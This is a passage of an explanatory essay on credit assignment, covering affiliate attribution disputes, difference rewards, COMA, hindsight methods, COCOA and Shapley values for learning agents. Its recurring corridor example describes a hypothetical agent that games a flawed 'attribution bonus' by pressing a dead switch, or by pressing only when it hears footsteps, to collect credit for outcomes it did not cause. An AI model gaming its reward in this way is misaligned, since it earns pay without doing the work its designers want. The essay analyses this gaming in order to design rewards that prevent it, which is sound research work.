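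The test purchases compare the same sale with and without Honey, so they show who got the commission but not whether Honey ever helps bring about a sale. PayPal argued that many purchases would not have happened without Honey's coupons and rewards. The US District Court for the Northern District of California answered that this might well be true, but that it would affect the amount of damages, not whether the affiliates could sue. The number of Honey's sales that would have happened anyway is therefore still unknown.

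According to PPC Land, as of 11 August 2026 the two sides were exchanging evidence and the judge had not yet decided whether the affiliates could sue as a class. Three affiliate networks had penalised Honey in January, and one of them, Awin, said its own investigation had confirmed breaches of its policies. PayPal said the code responsible dated from before it bought Honey, affected less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic and was no longer active. MegaLag, the investigator whose videos prompted the case, disputes the 0.1% figure, and PPC Land's article relies heavily on his account.

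Capital One faced a similar lawsuit over its shopping extension and agreed in December 2025 to settle for about $4 million, as ABA Banking Journal's *Virginia district court grants preliminary approval for settlement in influencer lawsuit* (2026) reports. The case therefore won't produce a verdict on what the extension did.

### Berman's model

These cases show that people exploit timing rules, but not whether an advertiser would do better with some other rule. Ron Berman, a marketing scholar, has studied that question mathematically. Berman (2013), in *Beyond the Last Touch*, a working paper, models two publishers, meaning websites that show ads, and an advertiser that pays them. If the publishers show each consumer $a_1$ and $a_2$ ads, the fraction of consumers who buy is

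$$x = b + (1-b)(a_1+a_2)^\rho.$$

Here $b$ is the fraction of people who would buy without seeing ads, and $\rho$ controls whether each extra ad adds less than the one before ($\rho<1$) or more ($\rho>1$). Showing $a$ ads costs a publisher $a^2/2$. The advertiser sets the price that maximizes its profit.

In the simplest case, nobody buys without ads and each ad adds the same amount ($b=0$, $\rho=1$). For this case, Berman's formulas give the following results, where 100% is the number of ads that would maximise the combined profit of the advertiser and the publishers.

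| What the advertiser pays for | Ads shown by each publisher |
|---|---|
| Each ad | 50% |
| Each sale, with a fixed share to each publisher | 25% |
| Each sale, with everything to the last touch | 86% |

Payment by fixed shares does worst because of free riding. A publisher earns a share of the sales that the other publisher's ads bring in but bears the full cost of its own ads, so it shows too few. Last-touch counteracts this by making the publishers compete for credit, since an extra ad may produce a sale and also improves the publisher's chance of being last. This effect is perhaps the best theoretical argument for a timing rule. In this example, the advertiser's profit is also highest with last-touch.

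The 86% depends on how well publishers can predict when a consumer will buy. Berman models this uncertainty by multiplying each publisher's number of ads by a random number between 1 and $d$ and crediting the publisher with the larger result. The table uses $d=10$. As $d$ falls, luck matters less and the publishers compete harder. At $d=5$, in this example, they would spend everything they earned on showing ads, and from that point on the model no longer has a stable outcome of this kind. So last-touch stops working when publishers can time their ads too well, a weakness it shares with short windows.

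The other strategy in the working paper is to exploit purchases that would happen anyway. Suppose a single publisher knows which consumers will buy regardless of ads, and the advertiser does not. If the publisher receives a commission on every sale, whether or not it showed the buyer an ad, it has no reason to waste ads on people who are sure to buy. Under last-touch attribution, it shows them as many ads as it shows everyone else. If it treated the two groups differently, the advertiser could work out which buyers were sure to buy and refuse to pay for them. Requiring an agent to have acted to earn credit therefore has the same effect here as in the corridor.

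Berman then looked for signs of both strategies in a British car-rental campaign from 2013. About 13.4 million people saw its ads on eight publishers, and 6,030 of them rented a car, a rate of 0.045%. Among people who saw no ads, the rate was 0.010%. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 6,030 would have rented without seeing the ads. The true number could be much higher, because the publishers chose who saw the ads and had an incentive to choose likely customers. One publisher, which specialised in advertising to people who had already shown interest, received credit for 3,769 of the rentals.

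Berman's own estimate, which used the Shapley value (a contributor's average marginal contribution), reclassified more than 1,000 rentals credited to publishers as rentals that would have happened anyway. Several publishers lost much of their credit. In a separate statistical test, no publisher had a clearly positive effect. He concluded that some publishers were targeting certain buyers to game the payment scheme. The data fit that explanation but can't rule out others, because the ads weren't randomly assigned. He recommended that advertisers require publishers to withhold ads from some consumers as an experiment.

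Berman later rewrote the paper as *Beyond the Last Touch* (2018), with a different model and a less favourable verdict on last-touch. In the new model, two publishers sell ads by auction and know no more than advertisers about how well the ads work. One advertiser buys from both publishers and uses attribution to decide how much to bid. Last-touch leads it to buy too many ads. In the 2013 model, last-touch could beat the alternatives if publishers' timing was poor enough. In the 2018 manuscript, there is always an alternative, either the Shapley value or no attribution, that earns the advertiser at least as much as last-touch. The abstract of the journal version, published that year, says more mildly that last-touch often lowers the advertiser's profit.

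The results are compatible because the 2013 model describes how publishers act to earn commissions, while the later one describes how an advertiser bids. The 2018 manuscript also finds, surprisingly, that last-touch favours publishers that consumers visit early. Berman explains that last-touch assigns the whole effect of any overlap between ads to the second publisher, so if the second ad adds less than the first, the earlier publisher loses no credit.

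Even in the worst case, every method in the 2018 model gives the advertiser more than 85% of the profit it could make with complete information. That may help explain why so many advertisers stay with a rule as simple as last-touch. But nobody in that model buys without seeing an ad, so the 85% figure doesn't include what an advertiser loses by paying for customers it would have had anyway.

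## The case for paying only the difference the agent made

### Paying for lift

An advertiser that pays by last touch pays for some customers it would have had anyway. One remedy is to work out how many and subtract them from the bill. Similarly, the corridor's owner would pay an agent a bonus only for its lift, which is how much worse the outcome would have been without that agent.

Pressing the working switch raises the chance of light from 0.672 to 0.771. If the agent is rewarded only for that increase, a press earns 0.098 on average, or a little under 0.05 after the penalty, so the agent keeps pressing. Pressing the dead switch doesn't change the chance of light and loses 0.05, so the agent stops, whereas the attribution bonus gave it a net 0.62. Rewarding only the increase also ranks the two corridors correctly, since a press now earns 0.03 in the busy one and 0.27 in the quiet one.

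The owner could calculate the payment by subtracting 0.672 from each outcome. The agent would then gain 0.328 when the lamp came on and lose 0.672 when it didn't, whether or not it had pressed. Alternatively, if the sensor logs every firing, including those after the lamp is already lit, the owner could check which presses made a difference and pay 1 for those and nothing for the rest. About one press in ten makes a difference. Both methods pay the same on average, but checking the log is less noisy because a lucky run of firings no longer affects the agent's pay.

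### The condition on the baseline

The general theory behind this comes from *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, by the NASA researchers Wolpert and Tumer (1999). They wanted to run large systems, such as communication networks or groups of satellites, with many small learning programs, and asked what reward each program should receive so that the whole system does well.

They looked for rewards with two properties. Factoredness means that an agent can raise its own reward only by actions that also raise the team's. Learnability means that an agent can see the effect of its own actions in its reward.

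Factoredness is harder to achieve than it seems. In the traffic example, each driver wants a quick journey and the team's reward is the sum of the drivers' rewards, so anything that speeds up every driver raises the total. But drivers who each pursue their own quick journey still cause a jam, because one driver can gain by slowing down the others.

Giving every agent the team's reward in full is factored, trivially. So is a large family of other rewards, and the proof takes two lines. Write $R(a,z)$ for the team's reward when the agent takes action $a$ and everything else, including the other agents, does $z$. Pay the agent

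$$U(a,z) = R(a,z) - D(z),$$

where the baseline $D(z)$ can be any quantity that does not depend on $a$. Now compare two actions, $a$ and $a'$, with everything else the same:

$$U(a,z) - U(a',z) = [R(a,z) - D(z)] - [R(a',z) - D(z)] = R(a,z) - R(a',z).$$

Because the baseline cancels, switching from one action to another changes the agent's reward by exactly as much as the team's, so the best action for the team is also the best for the agent. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari express this result in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* by saying that every reward of this form is factored.

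The result holds only if the agent's own action does not affect the baseline, even indirectly. The agent could affect it indirectly if, for instance, other agents react to what this one does and the baseline changes with their behavior.

The attribution bonus breaks this condition. It gives the agent the full outcome after a press and nothing otherwise, which is the same as subtracting 0 when the agent presses and the whole outcome when it waits. An owner who subtracted 0.672 only after a press would also break the condition. An agent with a dead switch could then press only when it heard footsteps and net 0.23 each time.

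Even when the condition holds, the proof covers only one agent's choice with everything else fixed. Suppose a lamp lights only if two agents press two switches at the same moment. If neither is pressing, an agent can't improve anything by pressing alone, so both may keep waiting. Neither a difference payment nor a shared reward solves this problem.

### Noise from everyone else

The shared reward is already factored, so the reason to subtract anything from it is learnability. Suppose the owner pays the agent for every lit corridor in a building with 100 of them, each with its own sensor, and the agent controls a working switch in just one. Pressing the switch is worth 0.048 more than waiting, but the other 99 lamps go on and off whatever the agent does. The table shows how many tries it takes before that 0.048 difference reaches two standard errors.

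| What the owner pays for | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| All 100 corridors | About 75,000 presses and as many waits |
| The agent's own corridor | About 680 presses and as many waits |
| The agent's own corridor, minus what the sensor did there | About 150 presses |

In the last case, waiting always earns 0, so the agent has no variation to average out. The best action is the same in all three rows, and the agent would eventually find it in each.

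*Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains the gain with a ratio. The ratio divides how strongly the agent's own action affects its reward by how strongly everyone else's actions affect it. Subtracting a good baseline raises the ratio by shrinking the denominator without changing the numerator.

Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a packing problem, in which 20 agents each chose a bin for one item and the team tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with a difference payment used 3.3 bins on average, compared with 7.8 for agents with the shared reward. The difference payment brought 72% of runs to within one bin of the best value, while no run with the shared reward got that close. Both groups used the same learning algorithm, so the payment rule explains the gap. However, the runs were short and a shared reward mainly slows learning, so longer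 runs might have narrowed the gap.

### Default actions and averages

The best-known payment of this kind is the difference reward. It compares what the team got with what it would have got if the agent had taken some fixed default action $c$ instead:

$$\text{difference reward} = R(a,z) - R(c,z).$$

For the lamp, the natural default is not to press. The second term involves only $c$ and $z$, so the condition holds whichever default the designer picks. Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the wonderful life utility, which recalls the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

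The default affects how fast agents learn. In another of Wolpert and colleagues' experiments, agents chose formats for their home music systems, and each agent's satisfaction depended on its neighbours' choices. Setting the default to "chooses every format" worked far better than setting it to "chooses no format at all", which made the payment close to the Groves mechanism, a scheme from economics that pays people their marginal contribution.

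Designers can avoid picking a default by comparing the agent's action with its own average behaviour. If $f(a')$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a'$, the aristocrat utility is

$$R(a,z) - \sum_{a'} f(a')\,R(a',z).$$

Suppose the agent presses the working switch half the time, so its average chance of light is 0.721. Before the penalty, the agent earns $0.771 - 0.721$, or about 0.049, for pressing and about $-0.049$ for waiting. The difference between these two rewards is still the lift, 0.098.

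As the agent presses more often, its average rises and each press earns less. An agent that always presses earns 0, but would lose 0.098 by waiting. The aristocrat utility is therefore an odd wage, since a reliable worker earns nothing, but it is a good signal to learn from. Tumer and Wolpert show in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that, under mild approximations, it is the most learnable payment of the form $R - D$.

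In their experiment, 100 to 1,000 agents each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, so that the devices' errors would cancel out. Agents with the shared reward struggled to learn. Agents with the aristocrat utility did best, and with 1,000 devices they did up to twenty times better than a simple search. The lead they had over agents with the wonderful life utility also grew with the number of agents.

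### COMA

Both payments require a value for something that didn't happen. A designer with a simulator can get this value by rerunning the same moment with a different action, but that takes an extra run for every agent, and many environments don't allow it. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduces COMA, a method that uses a critic to estimate the value instead. COMA has become a standard reference point for training teams.

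COMA trains a single critic that sees the whole situation $s$ and every agent's action. It predicts $Q(s,a,z)$, the total future reward to the team if this agent does $a$ and the others do $z$. The credit for the agent's action is

$$A(a) = Q(s,a,z) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,Q(s,a',z),$$

where $\pi(a')$ is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to $a'$. This is the aristocrat utility with the critic's predictions in place of real rewards, so it is only as good as the critic. The algorithm then makes actions with positive credit more likely and actions with negative credit less likely. The critic has no further role after training, when each agent acts on what it can see for itself.

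Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the aristocrat utility because it moves as the agent learns. If an agent estimates what each action pays, and the pay includes an average of its own habits, then new habits change the pay and new pay changes the habits. COMA avoids this circle because it adjusts the probabilities directly. Each adjustment is the credit multiplied by the gradient $\nabla\log\pi(a)$, which is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the chosen action, the expected effect on the adjustment is zero:

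$$\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\;b \;=\; b\,\nabla\sum_{a}\pi(a) \;=\; b\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing all of them by the same amount has no net effect. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general rule that a baseline can be anything independent of the agent's action. Wolpert and Tumer needed the same condition.

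Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the computer game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit and seeing only as far as the unit could shoot. All the agents received the same reward. They isolated the baseline's effect by comparing COMA with a version that had the same kind of critic but subtracted a prediction based only on the state of the battle. Subtracting that prediction leaves the effects of teammates' moves in each agent's learning signal, whereas COMA's baseline takes those moves as given. The last column shows results for a simple hand-written rule that sends the units forward and concentrates their fire.

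| Team | Wins with the ordinary baseline | Wins with COMA | Wins with the hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 39% | 47% | 63% |

COMA won more often in every battle, though the margins of error overlap in all but the five-wraith battle. Better credit helped, but in the hardest case, the mixed team of dragoons and zealots, both learned versions still did worse than the hand-written rule.

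COMA calculates how an action affects whatever reward the designer supplies. If that reward were still the attribution bonus, COMA would teach the agent to press the dead switch. To prevent capture, the owner has to train the agent on the outcome itself, a lit corridor, and use COMA to calculate the agent's contribution to it. The next two methods also depend on rewarding the outcome itself.

### Separating skill from luck

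The second controller is often the weather, the market or a motion sensor rather than a teammate. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) treat all such influences as luck and try to remove them from the agent's credit.

They illustrate the idea with a football match. Alice has just moved to a new city and joins a game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. An ordinary learning algorithm would reinforce everything Alice did, including her mistakes. Subtracting what she expected before the match wouldn't help much, because she knew nothing about Megan and would have put their chances of winning at about 50%. After the match, Alice knows Megan is good enough that a win was nearly certain, so the baseline should be close to 1 and Alice's credit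 close to 0.

The credit for an action at step $t$ is therefore

$$G_t - V(X_t,\Phi_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the return that followed, $X_t$ is what the agent knew at the time, and $V$ is the return to expect given both that and $\Phi_t$, some information from later on. Mesnard and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average if, given $X_t$, the later information is independent of the action. It also brings the credit at least as close to zero on average, in squared terms, as a baseline without hindsight. Megan's talent qualifies because Alice did nothing to cause it.

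For the lamp, $\Phi_t$ can be whether the sensor fired within the window. When the sensor fired, the lamp was certain to come on, so the baseline is 1 and a press gets no credit. When it didn't fire, a press had a 0.3 chance of lighting the lamp, so the baseline is 0.15 for the agent that presses the working switch half the time. In that case, a press that lit the lamp gets 0.85, while a failed press or a wait gets $-0.15$. Averaged over all cases, a press gets 0.049 and a wait gets $-0.049$, as with the aristocrat utility.

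The method fails if the hindsight information $\Phi_t$ is chosen badly. If $\Phi_t$ recorded whether the lamp came on, the baseline would always match the outcome and the credit would be 0. The agent would then learn as if its actions made no difference, which Mesnard and colleagues call "learned helplessness".

In practice, a neural network computes $\Phi_t$ after the whole attempt is over. A second network is trained to predict the agent's action from $\Phi_t$, while the first is trained to predict the return without making the action easier to predict. This never removes all information about the action from $\Phi_t$. In a simple test with adjustable noise, the method held up well as the noise grew, while ordinary learning got much worse. With almost no noise, however, the method lost some performance because $\Phi_t$ still contained traces of the action, which led it to attribute part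 of the agent's own success to chance.

The main experiment has three rooms. The first contains a key, which earns no reward when the agent picks it up. The second contains ten apples, each worth 1 in some attempts and 10 in others. In the third, an agent with the key can open a door for a reward of 1. The value of the apples changes the total by up to 90 points, which makes the 1 point for opening the door hard to detect. A standard method needed around three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, while the hindsight method learned to do so quickly and consistently. When the apples were always worth 1, both methods solved the task perfectly, so the hindsight method's advantage came from handling the random variation in the apples' value.

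### COCOA and the other action

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, start from the question in their title, whether the agent would still have got the reward if it had done something else. Their method, COCOA, scores each action's contribution to each reward separately. For a reward that can come only once, the score is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(u\mid s,a)}{P(u\mid s)} - 1 = \frac{P(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1.$$

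Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $u$ the rewarding outcome, such as the lamp coming on. The first fraction divides the chance of the outcome after this action by its chance under the agent's usual mix of actions. A positive score means the action made the outcome more likely, and 0 means it made no difference. For rewards that can come repeatedly, the chances become sums over all later steps.

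The second fraction equals the first but is easier to learn. It is the share of rewarded occasions on which the agent had taken this action, divided by how often the agent takes the action overall. For the agent that presses the working switch half the time, the first fraction gives pressing a score of $0.771/0.721 - 1$, or about 0.068. Of the occasions when the light was on, 53.4% followed a press, so the second fraction gives $0.534/0.5 - 1$, which is also 0.068. Waiting scores $-0.068$. With a dead switch, exactly half of the lit occasions would follow a press, so pressing and waiting would both score 0.

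Because the score compares actions in the same situation, it also avoids rewarding an agent that presses a dead switch when it hears footsteps. Given footsteps, the lamp is just as likely to come on if the agent waits, so the score is 0, as long as $s$ includes the footsteps and the agent sometimes waits when it hears them.

Unlike the hindsight method, COCOA doesn't hold luck fixed. If the sensor fired on a particular evening and the lamp would have come on anyway, COCOA scores a press of the working switch at 0.068, because that is the press's average contribution. The hindsight method scores it at zero. Meulemans and colleagues propose future work on a version that holds outside influences fixed.

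COCOA was tested on a simplified key-and-door task, a straight track with a key, a door 100 steps later with treasure behind it, and apples of varying value on the way. When given the true scores, COCOA solved the task almost immediately. When it had to learn the scores with a neural network, it still needed fewer attempts than every rival method. As the track got longer, the other methods found the treasure less and less often, while COCOA's results stayed fairly steady. Picking up the key has no effect on the apples, so its score for them is 0 and their random values drop out of the calculation.

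One version of COCOA identified rewards only by their size. It did noticeably worse when some apples were worth as much as the treasure, because it could not distinguish the two. Another version, which learned features of the rewarding objects, still performed well. These tests used tiny artificial environments designed so that credit assignment was the only hard part.

### Why credit for reaching a state goes wrong

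COCOA improves on an earlier method, Hindsight Credit Assignment, which scores an action by how much it contributed to reaching a later state rather than a reward. This is a problem because a state usually contains traces of what the agent did.

Suppose the dead switch stays down after a press. The final state is then "lamp on, switch down" or "lamp on, switch up". The agent can reach the first only by pressing, so $P(a\mid s,u)$ for a press is 1, and the score is $1/0.5 - 1 = 1$. The press gets a high score even though it changed only the position of the switch.

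Meulemans and colleagues call these spurious contributions. They prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method is no better than the simplest one, which credits each action with all the reward that follows it. Detailed states are useful for choosing actions, but the more detail they contain, the more credit goes to actions that changed the state without helping to produce the reward.

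"Lamp on, switch down" is also the event that triggers the attribution bonus. Hindsight Credit Assignment, however, gives waiting an equally undeserved score whenever the lamp comes on with the switch up. Over many tries the two errors cancel, leaving noise but no lasting preference for the dead switch. The attribution bonus has no matching reward for waiting, so its error never cancels.

### From game worlds to language models

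The methods described so far predate most training of language-model agents. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models that appeared between January 2024 and July 2026, some of them based on hindsight or counterfactual comparisons. The action being credited may now be a word, a tool call, a message or a whole turn in a conversation.

That makes the problem with states more urgent. A language-model agent's state normally includes the conversation so far, which records all its earlier actions. If such an agent earned credit for reaching a later state, every action along the way would look essential to reaching that state, just as the press looked essential to "switch down".

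Recent work also defines the comparison more strictly. For Zhang, the credit for an action is the average difference in reward between taking it and taking a stated alternative from the same starting point. This difference depends on the alternative, the policy that carries on afterwards, the time allowed and the method of scoring, so all four must be fixed in advance. Zhang proves that restoring the same state and running both actions under the same rules gives an unbiased estimate. Scores from critics or from other models acting as judges count only as stand-ins until they have been checked against such runs.

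Larger teams have brought back the noise problem that Wolpert and Tumer described in 1999. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* cites a system whose agents take up to 1,500 coordinated steps, so a single final reward gives very little information about each decision. If every message gets equal credit, a message that decided the result gets no more than a routine one. The survey reports an argument that counterfactual credit for individual messages suits this setting because a few messages matter far more than the rest.

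Some designers now combine the two kinds of payment. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language models with a weighted sum of three rewards: a shared one for the right answer, one for each agent's marginal contribution, and one for using tools properly. Mixing the first two does no harm if the marginal reward meets the independence condition, because both then rank an agent's actions in the same order. The tool-use reward isn't guaranteed to preserve that order, and it could encourage calls that contribute nothing to the answer.

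*Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the two-switch trap. It treats the team's reward as a sum of parts, each available only if a particular group of agents cooperates, and considers the contributions of groups of several sizes. With two switches, comparing the reward when both agents press with the reward when neither does reveals a gain that comparisons of one agent at a time cannot show.

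But most of the new methods are for a single model. Only four of Zhang's 56 deal with several agents, where one learner is most likely to be rewarded for another's work.

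## The case for paying the team or splitting the reward

### One reward for everyone

Unlike a difference payment, a shared reward needs no estimate of what would have happened without the agent. Every agent receives the team's full reward, so none gains by claiming credit for the result. In the corridor, this is the unconditional payment for light, under which the agent left the dead switch alone. Listening for footsteps and signing other heuristics' discoveries also earn nothing extra, since neither changes the outcome.

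A shared reward is poor evidence of who is useful, because an agent that does nothing earns as much as its teammates. Paying every agent the full reward is also expensive if the reward is real money. If a lit corridor is worth 1 to the owner, paying one agent 1 for it uses up all of that value, and paying two agents 1 each costs twice what the light is worth. A team funded only by what it earns must split the reward instead.

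### Why dividing the reward weakens it

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied such teams, whose members can see what the team produces but not how hard anyone else works. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), it arises when an action has a downside for the agent that takes it and others can't observe the action well.

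Holmström proved that no way of dividing the output exactly will make everyone work as hard as they should. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, goes through the proof. Let $x$ be the team's output, $a_i$ the effort of member $i$, and $v_i(a_i)$ what that effort costs the member. The team does best if each member works until a little more effort would cost as much as it produces:

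$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

A member who receives $s_i(x)$ when the output is $x$ will instead stop when

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

The two conditions agree only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, meaning each member gains a full dollar for every extra dollar the team earns. But if the payments always add up to the output, the slopes $s_i'(x)$ add up to 1, so they can't all equal 1 in a team of two or more.

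Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. The full proof also covers sudden bonuses and fines. If someone slacks off a little and output falls by a dollar, nobody knows who it was. The rule therefore has to deter everyone, and it can do that only by cutting every member's pay by about a dollar. In a team of ten, total pay would have to fall by about ten dollars when there is only one dollar less to share.

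The loss can be large. If each unit of effort adds one unit of output and effort $a$ costs $a^2/2$, the surplus (output minus the cost of effort) is highest when everyone chooses an effort of 1. Two members with equal shares each choose 0.5, and the team gets 75% of the highest possible surplus. Ten members each choose 0.1, and the team gets 19%.

### Two ways around the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply if a team's pay doesn't have to add up to its output. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. With the two workers above, the bonus could be 0.75 each for an output of 2. Each spends 0.5 on effort and gains 0.25, and either would lose the whole bonus by slacking.

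Someone outside the team has to keep the remaining 0.5, or the entire output if it comes to only 1.99. That person would gain by secretly paying one worker to slack off. The bonus also allows a second stable outcome in which neither worker makes any effort, because one worker alone would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.75.

The other way is to pay every member the full output and charge each a fixed fee, as *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) explains. Each of the two workers would receive the whole output of 2 and pay a fee of 1. A worker who produces one more unit earns one more unit, so both choose the efficient effort. After fees, they receive 2 in total, which equals their output. This doesn't contradict Holmström, because his condition requires payments to equal output at every level, and here they are equal only when output is 2. If output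 fell to zero, each worker would owe 1, which many workers couldn't afford.

The fee has the same effect as a baseline that does not depend on the agent's action, such as the 0.672 that the corridor's owner could subtract from every outcome. A shared reward and a difference payment can therefore give an agent the same incentive and differ only in cost and noise.

For software in training, reward is only a number, so the designer can give every agent a full copy and ignore Holmström's limit. Dividing the reward instead would be a mistake, because it can discourage worthwhile actions. If the lamp's agent received half the reward, a working press would add 0.049 to its total but still subtract 0.05, so the agent would stop pressing the switch even though it is worth pressing.

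### What a shared reward hides from a learner

An agent that receives a full copy of the reward still has to learn what its own actions contribute. As in the building with 100 corridors, everyone else's results add noise, so the number of tries it needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team. Employers face a similar problem when they see only a team's joint output. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) shows that small teams can then write more efficient contracts than large ones, and reports American survey data that fit this result. A weak signal may also be one reason some members of trained teams become lazy.

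The problem is harder still when agents can't see how they help one another. Malenfant and Richards study this with a small task in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents move around a grid, each seeing only the nine cells around it. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn 1.0 if both doors are open within 150 steps. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it where the other can find it. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or never touched it, so Malenfant and Richards call the drop a "hidden gift".

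They trained nine kinds of learner, including COMA, the method from the previous section that compares an agent's action with its average behaviour. They trained each kind ten times, with 10,000 rounds in each of 32 parallel copies of the task. After training, all nine opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Some still opened their own doors regularly but then kept the key. In an earlier write-up of the task, Malenfant and Richards (2025) report that four of the team methods stopped dropping the key altogether.

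Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no real difference. Telling them their own last action helped only the simplest learners, which adjusted their policies directly and had no special machinery for teams. These learners then opened both doors far more often than random agents, though results varied a lot between runs. So the missing information was about the agent's own action, not its partner. An agent that didn't know it had dropped the key couldn't connect the drop with a reward that arrived many steps later.

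Part of the remaining instability came from the partner, whose behaviour changed as it learned. An agent is rewarded for dropping the key only if its partner has learned to pick it up and use it. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the learning rule to account for the partner's learning. The version that worked best used only the agent's own policy, as a stand-in for its partner's. It gave steadier results than either the uncorrected rule or an established method that inspects the partner's policy. However, the correction requires the designer to know which part of the reward is shared.

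These results count against the learning algorithms more than against the shared reward, since dropping the key was always the best policy. Each agent also received an individual reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, so it learned to hold on to the key first. Still, removing either part of the reward made the agents do worse. COMA also failed, which Malenfant and Richards attribute to its counterfactual baseline, which made the learning signal far too negative. Rewarding agents for their individual contributions therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem of help that nobody can see.

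### The Shapley value

The second alternative divides the result among the contributors, but according to what each one adds. To find a contributor's Shapley value, imagine everyone joining the team one at a time in a random order, and note how much the result improves when that contributor joins. The average improvement over all possible orders is the Shapley value. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ contributors and $v(S)$ is the result that a group $S$ would achieve alone, contributor $i$ gets

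$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have joined before $i$ does. With two controllers, $A$ and $B$, there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\bigl[v(A) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(A,B) - v(B)\bigr].$$

The table compares it with the difference reward for an outcome worth 1 that occurred when both controllers acted.

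| Case | Difference rewards for A and B | Shapley values for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Either controller is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both are needed | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Only A has any effect | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The first row is a case of overdetermination, in which either cause alone was enough for the outcome. Removing either controller changes nothing, so neither gets a difference reward, and the light seems to have no cause. In the second row, removing either controller eliminates the whole outcome, so the difference rewards add up to twice its value. Shapley values always add up to the actual gain. They give equal shares to contributors who play equal roles and nothing to a contributor who never changes the result. When two separate results are added together, each contributor's shares are added too. The Shapley value is the only rule with all these properties.

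If the owner wants to know how the lamp came to be lit, the half shares in the first row are more sensible than zero each. But if the owner wants to know whether $A$ should act next time, and $B$ will act anyway, then zero is the right share for $A$.

In the original corridor, the press alone would light the lamp with probability 0.3, the sensor alone with probability 0.672, and the two together with probability 0.771. The formula gives the press $\tfrac12(0.3) + \tfrac12(0.098)$, or 0.199, and gives the sensor the other 0.571. The agent earns about twice its lift of 0.098, but far less than the 0.771 it would get from the attribution bonus. Pressing a dead switch earns it nothing. The agent also goes to the better corridor, the quiet one, because a press earns 0.285 there and 0.165 in the busy one. But if each press cost 0.15, the agent would still press the original switch because its share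 is larger than that, and the owner would lose because the lift is smaller.

When both controllers are needed, the split errs in the opposite direction and pays too little. Suppose $A$'s action costs 0.6 and $B$'s costs 0.1. Both should act, since together they spend 0.7 to produce 1, but $A$ won't spend 0.6 to receive 0.5. It would act for a difference reward of 1. Holmström's theorem doesn't strictly cover the split, which uses more information than the total output, but the problem has the same source. Dividing an outcome exactly leaves too little for each contributor whose work was essential.

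Shapley values are therefore better suited to explaining or sharing out a result than to choosing actions. They can still work better than a cruder rule, as they sometimes did compared with last-touch attribution in Berman's models. The main practical difficulty is the number of groups to evaluate, which doubles with each added contributor. Three contributors make eight possible groups, counting the empty one, and twenty make more than a million.

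### Counterfactual Shapley credit

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Mingxuan Li, Kai-Zhan Lee and Elias Bareinboim apply the idea to a single agent. The contributors are the agent's own actions during one attempt, and a second controller counts as part of the environment. They begin with four criteria for a credit rule. Admissibility rules out credit for actions that caused nothing, and the attribution bonus fails it because it pays for such actions. Causal power requires some credit for every action that did cause the outcome. An action also earns more if the alternatives it improved on were more likely (causal normality) and if it changed the outcome by more (effect scaling).

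Their method works by replay, which means going back to an earlier moment in a simulator and trying something else. It runs in four steps:

1. Record an attempt, with its actions, its random events and its total reward.
2. Pick some of the actions at random and replace them with fresh choices from a baseline policy. During training, this is the agent's own current policy.
3. Run the attempt again. Wherever the situation and action match the recording, keep the recorded result, and elsewhere draw a new one.
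4. Subtract the new total from the old one, and use the formula's weights to divide the difference among the actions.

Li and colleagues prove that replacing the original rewards with these credits leaves the best policy unchanged.

They test the method on a task called Skill and Luck. The agent takes 100 steps, and its first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides it. The actions in between don't affect the reward. An agent that knows the right last action should choose the skill branch, where it gets a reward of 1 every time instead of half the time.

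If we ignore discounting, an agent that chooses at random gets a credit of 0.125 for the first action of a successful attempt on the skill branch and 0.375 for the last. These add up to 0.5, the amount by which the attempt beat the agent's average. On the luck branch, both actions get zero credit on average.

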